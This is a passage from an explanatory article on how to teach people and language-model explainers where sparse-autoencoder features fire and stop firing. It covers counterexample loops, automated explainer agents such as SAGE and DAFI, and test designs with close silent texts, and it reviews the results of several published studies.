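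Of the 50 people in the first group, 25 wrote accurate rules and 11 wrote something irrelevant. The other 14 described the type of question instead of its topic, or wrote rules that were too narrow or too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians. In a second group of 50, whose lesson highlighted important words but had no contrasting pairs or lists of typical words, only 14 wrote accurate rules.

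People with accurate rules also answered more accurately in the test. They scored 62.8 on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how well an answer's words match the correct ones, while the rest of their group scored 53.5. Some of this gap may exist because people who write good rules are also better at answering questions.

The group as a whole scored 58.2, almost the same as a third group (57.6) that had no lesson but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The lesson did improve people's judgement about when to answer for themselves. They scored 67.6 on the questions they kept, compared with 57.6 for the untaught group, but only 50.7 on the questions they handed over, compared with 57.8.

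The simulated AI followed simple rules about topics, and every teaching example came with a contrasting pair, yet half the people missed the pattern. Many network features are probably harder to learn. Asking a page's readers to write down a rule would at least expose rules that are too broad, which they might not notice if they only looked through the examples.

### Teaching grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero

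*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to teaching network features. AlphaZero is a program from Google DeepMind that taught itself chess and plays better than any human. The researchers looked for concepts inside its network that human players might not know and tried to teach them to four grandmasters using only example positions.

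Each concept is a direction in the network's internal representation, like a sparse-autoencoder feature, but the researchers found it in another way. AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing possible continuations of the game. For a given position, they recorded the network's activations along the continuation it preferred, z⁺, and along worse ones, z⁻. They then looked for the direction v with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfied

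v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step of the continuation, or the reverse if the plan was to avoid something. Other positions in which the same inequalities held served as examples of the concept.

Schut and colleagues first tested whether each direction found this way represented a concept that could be taught to a student network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained on examples of a concept improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts, and another filter removed 27.1% of the rest because human games could account for them too well.

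The grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then went through three phases:

1. They tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, with four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
2. They studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and continuations.
3. They solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

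| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 points |

All four improved, and together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. So a concept that a student network can learn may still be hard to teach people this way.

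The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Each change is a whole number of puzzles, and with 8 increases and 2 decreases the ordinary standard error across concepts would be at least 0.3, which would make the gain less certain than the paper suggests.

The study had no control group, so it can't show that learning the concepts caused the improvement. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random, but with only four per concept, one set could easily be harder than the other. The players may also have simply learned to look for surprising moves, a possibility the researchers raise. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, the comparison the researchers used for the student network, but this would have been hard to arrange with so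 few players at this level. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

The study also did not test whether the players knew where a concept stops applying. Every puzzle was an example of one of the concepts, and the players had to find a move, not decide whether the concept applied. One puzzle shows what a close silent example might have looked like. A grandmaster moved a bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero moved it first to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then to e3. Later in the continuation, White gives up the queen. This sacrifice leaves White better off if the pawn is on h6, but otherwise White loses. Two positions that differ only in where that pawn stands would show that the plan depends on it.

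### The order and layout of a page

For human readers of a feature page, the experiments suggest starting with clear firing texts, then adding silent texts with an obvious difference, and leaving subtle distinctions until later. The currency feature can serve as an example. Suppose the pool also contains "costs two pounds" and "weighs two pounds", and the feature fires only on the first. The page could show these six excerpts in order:

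| Order | Excerpt | Label | Word to mark | What the reader can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "twenty dollars" | fires | dollars | the main pattern |
| 2 | "forty yen" | fires | yen | other currencies count |
| 3 | "the bank closed" | silent | bank | the topic of money is not enough |
| 4 | "six kilograms" | silent | kilograms | other units do not count |
| 5 | "costs two pounds" | fires | pounds, costs | an ambiguous word counts when it means money |
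| 6 | "weighs two pounds" | silent | pounds, weighs | the same word does not count when it means weight |

The last two excerpts differ only in the verb, so they should appear next to each other. If they came first, a reader who didn't yet know the feature relates to money might conclude that it responds to the word "costs".

A longer page can show several texts of each kind, moving from obvious differences to subtle ones. Weak firings that don't fit the main pattern belong in a separate group near the end, labeled with their strength. If the feature has several senses, each should have its own sequence, starting with its clearest case.

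The page can hide each label until the reader has guessed it. After that, the excerpt should stay visible in a "fires" or "silent" column, as in the mushroom lessons, so readers don't have to rely on memory. They can write down a rule after the fourth excerpt and revise it at the end. If the rule is still wrong, the next excerpt should be a clear example that contradicts it. The evidence doesn't support labeling excerpts as easy or hard.

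Readers who already know the subject can start on the matched pairs sooner. A programmer learning what a code feature does may need only one or two clear cases first. Somebody who has never programmed will need more clear cases, each with a mark on the part that decides whether the feature fires.

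## Teaching a language-model explainer in several rounds

People who read a feature page usually all get the same examples. A language-model explainer can write a description, learn where it goes wrong and write another within minutes, so the teacher can find out what the explainer believes before choosing the next example. The loop has five steps:

1. Show the explainer a few labelled texts and ask for a description.
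2. Give the description to a judge, which says for every text on the shortlist whether the feature should fire.
3. Compare the judge's answers with the network's labels and list the mistakes.
4. Add one of the misjudged texts to the prompt, with its correct label, and ask for a new description.
5. Repeat until the description makes few enough mistakes or the prompt is full.

### Learning from counterexamples

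In the 1980s, the computer scientist Dana Angluin studied learners that ask two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner picks an input and asks for its label. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete rule and asks whether the rule is right. The teacher answers yes or gives a counterexample, an input on which the proposed and true rules differ. Each description in the loop works as an equivalence query, and the misjudged text is the counterexample.

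The teacher doesn't need a list of the explainer's possible readings, because the explainer writes down its reading in each round and the teacher checks only that one. Checking one reading against 500 texts takes 500 decisions, while checking a list of 20 readings would take 10,000. The method of Dasgupta and colleagues for unknown learners avoids a list in the same way.

Suppose the explainer chooses among N readings, one of which is right, and always picks one that fits every text it has seen. Each correction rules out at least the reading it has just proposed, so it needs at most N − 1 corrections, which could mean 999 for 1,000 readings. If it predicted each label by a majority vote among the remaining readings, every mistake would rule out at least half of them, and nine corrections would be enough. However, a description in words is rarely equivalent to such a vote. Both limits hold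 even if the teacher always gives the least useful counterexample, and a helpful teacher can succeed with fewer corrections.

### Two rounds on the currency feature

Suppose the explainer has seen "twenty dollars" (fires) and "the cat slept" (silent), and says that the feature is about finance. The loop could continue like this:

| Round | Text added | Explainer's description | Mistake the judge's answers reveal |
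|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | money and finance (R4) | "the bank closed" is silent |
| 1 | "the bank closed", silent | any unit after a number (R3) | "six kilograms" is silent |
| 2 | "six kilograms", silent | currency units (R2) | none |

The first correction also rules out R5 (quantities or finance), although the explainer never proposed it.

After the second correction, R1 (only the word "dollars") still fits all four texts. If the explainer had chosen it, "forty yen" would have been the next counterexample. The loop stopped without that text because this explainer chose R2, but another reader could choose R1 from the same four texts. A set built this way is therefore adapted to one explainer. If other models or people will use the examples, the teacher can run the loop with several explainers and combine the counterexamples.

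A description may make dozens of mistakes on a real shortlist, and it matters which ones the teacher shows. If the teacher shows a single text about a bank, the explainer may just add an exception and write "finance, except banks". Two or three texts about banks, shares and taxes make such a narrow exception harder to justify. The teacher should also check that the judge applied the description correctly, since a text that the judge misjudged gives the explainer no reason to change the description. The judge should then recheck the texts already in the prompt against each new description, because a language model may write one that contradicts an earlier example.

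### The first revision experiments

An early version of this idea appeared in the project that popularised explaining neurons with language models. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. According to David Atkinson and Sheridan Feucht's course notes *Automated Interpretability*, to score a description, a model read it and predicted the neuron's activation at every token. The score was usually the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

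GPT-4 revised each description by thinking up possible counterexamples, seeing how strongly the neuron responded to them, and rewriting the description. OpenAI's announcement of the project, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that scores rose but does not give the size of the gain. More than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly.

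A higher score of this kind doesn't necessarily mean the description gets the boundary right. Bills and colleagues' paper credits Leo Gao with first noticing that the explanations were overly broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later tested whether neurons fire on all the texts that fit GPT-4's descriptions and on no others, and found high error rates even for the most confident descriptions.

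The next step was to let the explainer experiment more freely. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a system that studies image networks. It can generate a picture, edit it, look at the activation and plan another test. The researchers tested MAIA on artificial neurons whose correct labels they knew. Human judges clearly preferred its descriptions to those of an earlier one-step method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions by people. Systems for text followed, including the tree-based explainer of Ma and colleagues.

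### Explainers that choose their own tests

SAGE, a system by Han and colleagues, writes a text to test a proposed explanation of a feature. It then accepts, rejects, or revises the explanation, or keeps it and tries another text. Han and colleagues compared SAGE with a baseline in which the same model, GPT-5, wrote a single description from the same examples where the feature fired strongly. The comparison covered ten features in each of four layers of three models.

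Han and colleagues measured generative accuracy, which is how reliably new texts written from a description make the feature fire, and predictive accuracy, which is how well the description predicts activations on other texts. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and layer, generative accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.59 and predictive accuracy from 0.64 to 0.71. Generative accuracy rose more, and it is also closer to the system's own loop, in which a model writes texts from a description and checks whether they make the feature fire. A description that is much too narrow can score perfectly on generative accuracy, because the measure only tests texts written from that description.

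InterpAgent, the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, can start from a question such as which features respond to Spanish. One agent looks for features that separate two groups of prompts, and another explains them. For each explanation, the second agent writes 12 prompts that should make the feature fire and 12 similar ones that should not. It then looks at its weakest results and revises the explanation.

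The first description of one feature was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. After revision, all the top-ranked descriptions included the fact that the texts were in informal French.

The overall results are less convincing. The researchers compared a one-step description with those from up to four rounds of revision, all by the same model, and counted how often each ranked first on seven measures:

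| Explainer | Features | One-step | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,500 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |

The researchers count a win by any of the four revised descriptions as a win for revision, which gives revision a success rate of about 80% with the two stronger models. But if all five descriptions were equally good, the four revisions would together win 80% of the time. For GPT-4o mini, the one-step description won more than twice as often as the description from any single round. The figures therefore don't show that a typical revision is better than the first attempt, although picking the best of several attempts may still help.

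On 26 features, InterpAgent made 13 model calls per feature instead of one, and used about 17,000 tokens instead of 727. It cost 34 times as much, but still only $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give their agent, DAFI, more freedom. It can fetch firing examples from Neuronpedia, or put nearly every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template and see which ones make the feature fire. It can also turn the feature up and see which words become more likely. It revises its descriptions for up to ten rounds, and chooses what to try next based on which test failed.

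For the description of what makes the feature fire, the score combines two shares. Act is the share of texts written to fit the description on which the feature fires, and Bnd is the share of similar texts written to fall outside it on which the feature is silent:

Input score = 2 · Act · Bnd / (Act + Bnd).

The score is high only if both shares are high. If the feature fired on every text that matched a description but also on half of the others, the description would score 0.67.

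On 100 features, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE 78.3%. DAFI used about 758,000 tokens per feature and SAGE about 796,000, both far more than InterpAgent. Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, reached 94.0% on 25 features with no budget limit, but used 13.3 million tokens per feature. DAFI also kept notes on revisions that had worked. After 120 features, these notes had raised the share of new features that passed all of DAFI's tests, including those about the feature's effect on the output, from 58% to 92%.

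Liu and colleagues compare DAFI with SAGE on the Input score, which DAFI uses to decide what to revise, and this weakens the comparison. The test texts also come from a model that reads the current description, so types of firing text that the model doesn't produce cannot lower the score.

None of the three comparisons includes an explainer given a single prompt with a well-chosen mix of texts where the feature fires and similar texts where it doesn't. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from using several rounds and how much from having evidence about where the feature doesn't fire.

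### Tests that fit the guess

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three numbers. Many guessed a rule such as "even numbers going up by two" and tested it on sets like 8, 10, 12. The answer was always yes, because the real rule allowed any increasing sequence. They could have learned that their rule was too narrow only by testing a set that broke it, such as 1, 2, 3.

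*FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), which turns this task into a game for language models, explains when each kind of test can work. A test that fits the guess can expose a mistake if the guess is wider than the true rule, but not if it is strictly narrower. An explainer that guesses "finance" may well test "the bank closed" and find that the feature doesn't fire. One that guesses "only the word dollars" will learn nothing from testing sentences about dollars, and has to try something like "forty yen", where it expects the feature not to fire.

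Testing cases that fit a guess is a sensible way to find out that the guess is too wide, so it is not always a sign of bias, but relying on it alone is a disadvantage. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) measures bias by the ratio of tests that contradict the current guess to tests that fit it. People with a higher ratio in Wason's task found the rule sooner and more often. The paper treats the same bias as a problem in language models and looks for ways to reduce it. It also describes an earlier benchmark with 50 hidden rules about three numbers. No model found more than 26% of the rules with up to 30 tests each, though that result predates the current generation of models.

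In its standard test, SAGE writes a text on which the feature should fire if the guess is right. This may explain why most of the corrections that Han and colleagues show make a description narrower. For instance, one went from land-based contexts in general to the word "terrestrial", and another from Java exceptions to the string "IllegalArgument". InterpAgent and DAFI always include texts on which the feature should not fire, which is safer, but they still have to produce the right ones.

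One of DAFI's successes shows the difficulty. Nearly all of one feature's 45 examples on Neuronpedia centred on the English word "the". The agent scanned the vocabulary and found 22 other tokens that made the feature fire, including the Italian "nella" ("in the") and related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. Yet a description that mentions only Italian words such as "nel" and "nella" received a perfect score on both parts of the test. A teacher who checked this description against the English examples would have found mistakes at once, unless the threshold excluded those examples.

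### When to let the explainer choose

A teacher's choice of examples helps most when the explainer has missed something it has no reason to suspect. Suppose a feature has a second sense that could be any of 1,000 unrelated topics. An explainer that has to guess the topic may need nearly 1,000 tests, but a teacher can immediately show it a text from that topic on which the feature fires, provided both the pool and the shortlist contain one.

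Having the explainer write its own tests works better than searching a pool when the pool lacks the necessary text. A pool may have no two sentences that differ only in whether they use "can't" or "won't", but a model can quickly write such a pair. In one trial, DAFI put each of 255,994 tokens right after the marker that starts a text, and one feature fired on none of them. The agent then put the word "Despite" before each token and found 39 that made the feature fire, including "flawless" and "reassurance". A teacher who only searched a pool might never have found this pattern.

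Scanning the vocabulary saves computation for a few features but not for many. Liu and colleagues calculate that for one feature, scanning processes 87% fewer tokens than running a standard collection of texts through the network. For 100 features, it processed 86% more, because one pass through the collection covers all of them, while the agent ran separate follow-up scans for each feature.

The two approaches also work well together. Angluin proved that a learner who can ask both kinds of question can efficiently identify any rule that a simple machine called a finite automaton can check, which neither kind of question allows by itself. For features, the explainer could run its own tests until it settles on a description, and the teacher could then search the pool for examples that the description gets wrong. This would take more work than either method alone, so it makes most sense for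 very important features.

Some explainers may also have memorised the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that an agent tested on whether it reproduces an earlier analysis may succeed because it has memorised that analysis or picked up superficial cues. Public descriptions of features could cause the same problem, so features from a newly trained autoencoder are a better test of whether the loop works.

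### What kind of reader a language model is

Earlier experiments suggest that people draw narrower conclusions from examples when they believe a teacher chose them. Nobody seems to have tested whether explainers do the same. A simple test would be to give an explainer the same texts in two separate runs, telling it in one that they were picked at random from texts where the feature fires and in the other that a teacher chose them, and compare how broad its descriptions are. The loop makes the answer less important, because a counterexample contradicts the description whatever the explainer assumes about the teacher.

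*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how language models teach. It gave models a task that people had done in an earlier study. A learner moves down through a network of points and collects the reward at each point it reaches, but knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees all the connections and the learner's route, and may reveal one connection to help the learner find a better route. A good teacher works out from the route which connections the learner doesn't know, while a lazier one just reveals a connection between large rewards.

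Each model taught 40 times, on 20 networks and their mirror images, without feedback on whether its advice had helped. Most models' choices best fit those of a Bayes-optimal teacher, which estimates what the learner is missing and reveals the connection that should help most. People were more divided, with some teaching this way and others using simpler rules. Much the same networks were hard for seven of the models as for people, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.89.

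The researchers then had some models mark three connections that the learner probably didn't know before they began teaching. This step had improved people's teaching, even after they stopped doing it. The models marked sensible connections, but their later teaching did not reliably improve, and some models taught worse. Anyone who uses a language model to choose counterexamples should therefore be cautious about adding a step such as "first list what the explainer might believe", because only a comparison with and without the step can show whether it helps.

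Harootonian and colleagues gave the models every connection and reward in a small network, so a model could in principle calculate the best answer. A model choosing texts to teach a feature would have to guess what the explainer will infer from them, so we can't tell from these results how well it would choose.

### Describing a feature without examples

*SAEVerbalizer* adds a feature's direction to a language model's internal representations, and the model then describes the feature without needing examples of where it fires. The model learns to do this by training on up to 48,000 features with descriptions from Neuronpedia.

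The researchers measured how often a judge thought the new descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's. The best version's descriptions agreed for 52.3% of features in a general test set, and for 80.5% and 56.1% in two sets whose Neuronpedia descriptions had passed a stricter quality check. Before training, the rate was at most 2.5% on each set.

A description can agree with Neuronpedia's and still be inaccurate, because Neuronpedia's descriptions come from examples and may be wrong. The model may also have learned their typical mistakes. When the two disagree, either can be better. Neuronpedia describes one feature as responding to "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new method's description is "forever", the word on which the feature consistently fires most strongly. The figures therefore can't settle whether reading a direction works better than reading examples. A description from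 the new method could still replace the first step of the loop, and counterexamples from the pool could then correct it.

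## Testing whether the reader learned the boundary

A reader who can label every excerpt on a page correctly may have learned only those excerpts. Revising a description over several rounds has the same weakness, because the teacher keeps correcting it until it fits the shortlist. To find out whether a reader knows where a feature stops firing, the teacher has to test the reader on texts that weren't used in teaching.

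### A test on new texts

Nobody appears to have run the whole of the following test on readers of network features, though researchers have used most of its parts:

1. Before choosing any examples, set aside some of the pool's documents for testing. Splitting by document prevents excerpts from the same article from appearing in both the lesson and the test.
2. Draw four groups of excerpts from these documents: strong firings, weak firings, close silent texts and random silent texts. If the feature has several senses, draw a group of firings for each.
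3. Run each excerpt through the network on its own, and drop it if shortening has changed its label.
4. Shuffle the excerpts and have the reader predict whether the feature fires on each one. Don't reveal the answers during the test, since the reader would learn from them.
5. Report the share of correct answers for each group separately.

Lamsiyah and colleagues call for testing a description on counterexamples and on texts that are close to firing ones but don't make the feature fire. They count correct predictions of whether the feature fires on unseen texts as only moderate evidence for the description. The evidence is stronger if the description also distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

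The currency feature shows why the groups need separate scores. Suppose its strong firings are all about dollars and its weak firings are about other currencies. Half of the close silent texts mention other units, half are about finance, and the random silent texts mention neither. Readers who apply their reading perfectly would get these shares right:

| Reading | Strong firings | Weak firings | Close silent | Random silent |
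|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: only "dollars" | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| R2: currency units (true) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| R3: any unit after a number | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| R5: quantities or finance | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

R1 is much too narrow and R5 is much too wide, yet both average 75%. If the test left out the close silent texts, R3 and R5 would look perfect.

The test should also include kinds of close silent texts that the page did not show. For instance, if the teacher found all the silent examples by searching for similar meanings, the test should include some silent texts with the same words in a different context.

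### Which readers to compare

A good score alone doesn't show that choosing the examples carefully helped. To test that, the teacher needs to compare four groups of readers: one that sees the chosen set, one that sees a random set of the same size and mix, one that sees only the examples where the feature fires most strongly, and one that sees no examples. Each reader should see only one set for a given feature.

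Readers who have seen no examples can only guess whether the feature fires on a text, so they should get about half the answers right when it fires on half the test texts. If they do better, something in the test gives the answers away. For example, a language model may have written the texts on which the feature doesn't fire, and written them in a stilted style.

When an explainer writes a description and a judge applies it, the score also depends on the judge. Paulo and colleagues gave the same descriptions to two judges, and the median detection score was 0.74 with the larger one and 0.70 with the smaller. That gap is larger than the differences they found between ways of sampling firing examples, so a comparison of example sets should use the same judge for all of them.

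*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses a similar comparison for features in image networks. The language model GPT-5.6-Terra sees one of four sets of images and predicts which of two new images activates a feature more. One set contains only the images that activate the feature most, and another adds those that activate it least. The other two also include reconstructions of the strongest images with the feature turned up and down. The test has 5,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and network, five for each of 1,000 features. Because the least activating images may look nothing like those on which the feature fires, a teacher could use the same design but replace them with images that closely resemble the firing ones and don't activate the feature.

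### Why random silent texts flatter a wide reading

Let p be the share of all texts on which the feature fires, r the share of firing texts that the reading accepts, and a the share of silent texts that it wrongly accepts. When the reading predicts firing, it is right in this share of cases:

precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·a).

For a feature that fires on one text in 10,000, the earlier reading that covered every firing plus 1% of the silent texts has a precision of only about 1%. Its accuracy would still be about 99.5% on a test with equal numbers of firing and random silent texts.

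A reading can score perfectly on random silent texts and still be bad. Suppose close silent texts make up 0.2% of the pool, and the reading accepts 30% of them but no other silent texts. In 10,000 texts, it then accepts about six silent ones and the single one on which the feature fires, so six of its seven predictions of firing are wrong. Yet it has a 94% chance of a perfect score on a sample of 100 random silent texts.

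The teacher could solve this by using more random texts, but would need many of them. If the reading predicts firing on none of n random silent texts, the teacher can be 95% confident only that it would do so on fewer than about 3/n of all silent texts. For 100 texts, that limit is 3%. To show that at least half of the predicted firings are right for a feature this rare, the teacher would need about 30,000 texts.

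It takes less work to search for texts that fit the reading and check how often the feature fires on them. For "any unit after a number", a simple search can collect 200 such texts from the test documents. The reading's precision is the fraction of these where the network's labels show the feature firing. The search must not be biased towards texts where the feature fires, and its results hold only for the kinds of text it can find.

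*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports this problem with a "stop" feature, where a description covering every "stop" scored highly. The paper warns that the problem gets worse as autoencoders grow, because their features become rarer and more specific.

### How many test texts

If a reader gets a share s of n texts right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 · √(s(1 − s)/n).

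A score of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way on 20 texts and about 8 on 100. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 250 texts. These numbers apply to each group separately, so a test with 100 texts split into four groups of 25 gives little information about any one group.

Tests that cover many features often use far fewer sentences per feature. Van der Ben and colleagues use ten random silent sentences for each one. If a judge rejects eight of the ten, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points. They aim for 250 features in each condition, so this noise mostly averages out, but the score for a single feature is unreliable.

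Comparing two readers takes fewer texts if both see the same ones. Only the texts that one reader gets right and the other gets wrong help show which reader is better. If there are 16 such texts and one reader is right on 13, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

### Scores on harder silent texts

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, from November 2026, contains the largest published comparison of random and close silent texts. For each feature, an explainer wrote a one-sentence description from one set of Wikipedia articles, and a judge applied it to excerpts from another set. The test used up to 50 firing excerpts from the whole range of strengths, 50 random silent excerpts, and up to 50 close silent excerpts, on which a feature with a similar direction fires.

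The judge's confidence was its log odds of "yes". The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random firing text gets a higher confidence than a random silent one. For example, if two firing texts get 3 and 1 and two silent texts get 2 and −4, the firing text is higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

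The models Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small took turns as explainer and judge. These are the results for 100 random features in each of eight networks, with two of the networks shown separately:

| Network | Qwen explains: random silent | Qwen explains: harder silent | Mistral explains: random silent | Mistral explains: harder silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |
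| Average of all eight | 0.792 | 0.677 | 0.757 | 0.679 |

On the harder texts, the judge ranks the silent text above the firing one in about a third of pairs. The choice of silent texts can also change how models compare. Descriptions of Gemma's features look clearly better than descriptions of GPT-2's on random texts, but the two are almost equal on harder texts. Qwen's apparent advantage over Mistral as an explainer also nearly disappears on the harder texts.

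The judge may apply a good description badly, or the boundary between two similar features may follow no rule that anyone could state, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean the descriptions are bad. AUROC also measures only how the judge ranks the texts. A judge that says "yes" to every text can still score 1 if it is more confident about the ones where the feature fires, so the report should also include the shares of texts the judge accepts.

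Random features may be easier to describe than important ones. The researchers also tested the 100 features in each network whose removal most damaged its predictions. In GPT-2, Qwen's explanations of these features scored 0.470 on random texts where the feature did not fire and 0.411 on harder ones, both worse than guessing. Many of these features help reproduce one very large component of the network's activations, so they may not follow a pattern in the text.

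*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines descriptions that fit many features. In one published set, the description "plural nouns" applied to 101 features. The paper proposes a test that finds the features that most often fire on the same texts as the target, then takes texts from each on which the target does not fire. Each of these is paired with a text on which the target fires, and the score is the share of pairs in which a judge finds that the description fits the firing text better. With a separate score for each similar feature, the teacher could also see which one to contrast with the target on the page.

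### Testing examples without a description

When a reader fails, the cause may be the lesson or the feature itself. Intruder detection, a method from Paulo and Belrose (July 2025), can help separate the two because it needs no description of the feature. The reader sees five excerpts of 32 tokens and must find the intruder, the one excerpt where the feature does not fire. The other four come from the same tenth of the feature's range of firing strengths, and the intruder comes from texts on which other features fire. Some tokens in each excerpt are marked. In the four firing excerpts, these are the tokens where the feature fires, and in the intruder they are chosen at random.

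Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features of a small language model and averaged 65%, or 78% when the excerpts came from the strongest tenth. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was usually less accurate, but it did well or badly on mostly the same features as they did, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

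If readers can spot the intruder but fail with a description, the description is probably the problem. If they fail at both, the feature may be hard to understand from examples. However, spotting the intruder is weak evidence that readers learned the boundary, because the intruder usually resembles a random silent text and its randomly marked tokens may give it away. A teacher could make the task harder by using a close silent text as the intruder, such as "six kilograms" among four texts about currencies, and marking the misleading word.

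Weak firings need their own group in the test because they often look different from strong ones. In a variant of the task, the feature fires on all five excerpts, and the model has to find the one from a different strength band. Llama 3.1 70B found a text from the weakest tenth among four from the strongest 51% of the time. When the strong text was the odd one out, accuracy was only about 13%, perhaps because the model treated the clearest example of the pattern as the one that belonged.

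### Texts that separate a topic from its wording

A reader may think a feature responds to a text's topic when it responds to the wording, and ordinary test texts won't reveal the mistake if topic and wording nearly always occur together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers picked the 100 features in each network layer that best distinguished written-out reasoning from ordinary web text, and tried to prove that these features did not detect reasoning.

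The first test was to insert a few of the words that most activated each feature into ordinary text, such as three words in a 64-token passage. Across the 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the candidate features by a statistically significant amount. These percentages include small effects, which account for 14 to 25 of the 100 features in each combination.

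For the features that survived, the language model Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each one responded to and wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- texts without reasoning that fitted the guess, which counted if the activation was more than half of the highest value on the reasoning texts
- paraphrases of reasoning texts that had activated the feature, which counted if the activation fell below 5% of that value.

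One feature responded to words such as "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step writing. It fired strongly on a text about wrapping plates and cups for packing, but not on a reworded calculation of the time between half past ten and noon. Of the 248 features tested this way, Gemini classified none as a genuine reasoning feature.

This is good evidence against "reasoning" as a description of these features, but it is less conclusive about what they do respond to, because Gemini proposed the new descriptions, wrote the tests and gave the verdicts. Some of the counterexamples are also debatable, since a person working out how to pack china is arguably reasoning. The researchers limit their conclusion to single features and leave open the possibility that a network represents reasoning across many features at once.

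The two kinds of counterexample make a useful fifth group in a test of readers. A reader who thinks the feature responds to the topic will wrongly predict that it won't fire on the text about china and that it will fire on the paraphrase.

### Features with random parts

A high score shows that a reading matches where the feature fires, but not that the feature matters to the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values. A model described 200 features of each autoencoder, using up to 15 of the texts where each feature fired most strongly. A judge then used each description to sort 50 texts where the feature fired from 50 random texts where it didn't. The judge's mean accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder of the same type.

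The constraint was fairly loose, since each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees and the part of the autoencoder that decides when a feature fires could be trained freely. When the researchers instead fixed that part at random values and trained the directions, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. In an untrained autoencoder, Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.54, barely above guessing.

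A reader can learn the boundary of a feature that plays no useful part in the network. This doesn't matter to readers who only want to know when the feature fires, but those who want to understand the network also need experiments that change the feature and observe the output. Korznikov and colleagues did not test readers on texts that closely resemble the ones where the feature fires but don't make it fire, and including such texts might have changed their results.

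### From symptoms to remedies

The pattern of mistakes across the groups usually suggests what to change on the page. Mistakes about tokens need a separate check, because a reader can pick the right passages for the wrong reason. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a description about words that indicate movement or progression scored 0.74 on a test of how similar whole passages are to the description, but the judge's token-by-token predictions correlated at only 0.04 with the real activations. In one passage, the judge chose "waited" and missed the "to" in "to close down", where the feature fired.

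| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misses weak firings | The page shows mostly strong ones | Add firing texts from the weaker bands, or raise the threshold if only strong firings matter |
| Accepts close silent texts | The reading is too wide | Add two or three different silent texts of the kind the reader accepts, and mark the misleading words |
| Knows one sense only | The other senses are missing or mixed together | Show each sense in its own group and state how many senses the teacher found |
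| Correct on the shown texts only | The reader has memorised examples or collected exceptions | Replace similar examples with varied ones, and ask for a general rule |
| Picks the right passages but the wrong token | The reader has learned the topic, not the trigger | Mark the firing token in every example, and have the reader predict tokens as well |
| Picks the right token but the wrong passages | The reader ignores the context | Add silent texts that contain the same token, and mark the earlier words that decide the label |

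After any of these changes, the next test needs new texts, because the mistakes on the old ones have already shaped the page.
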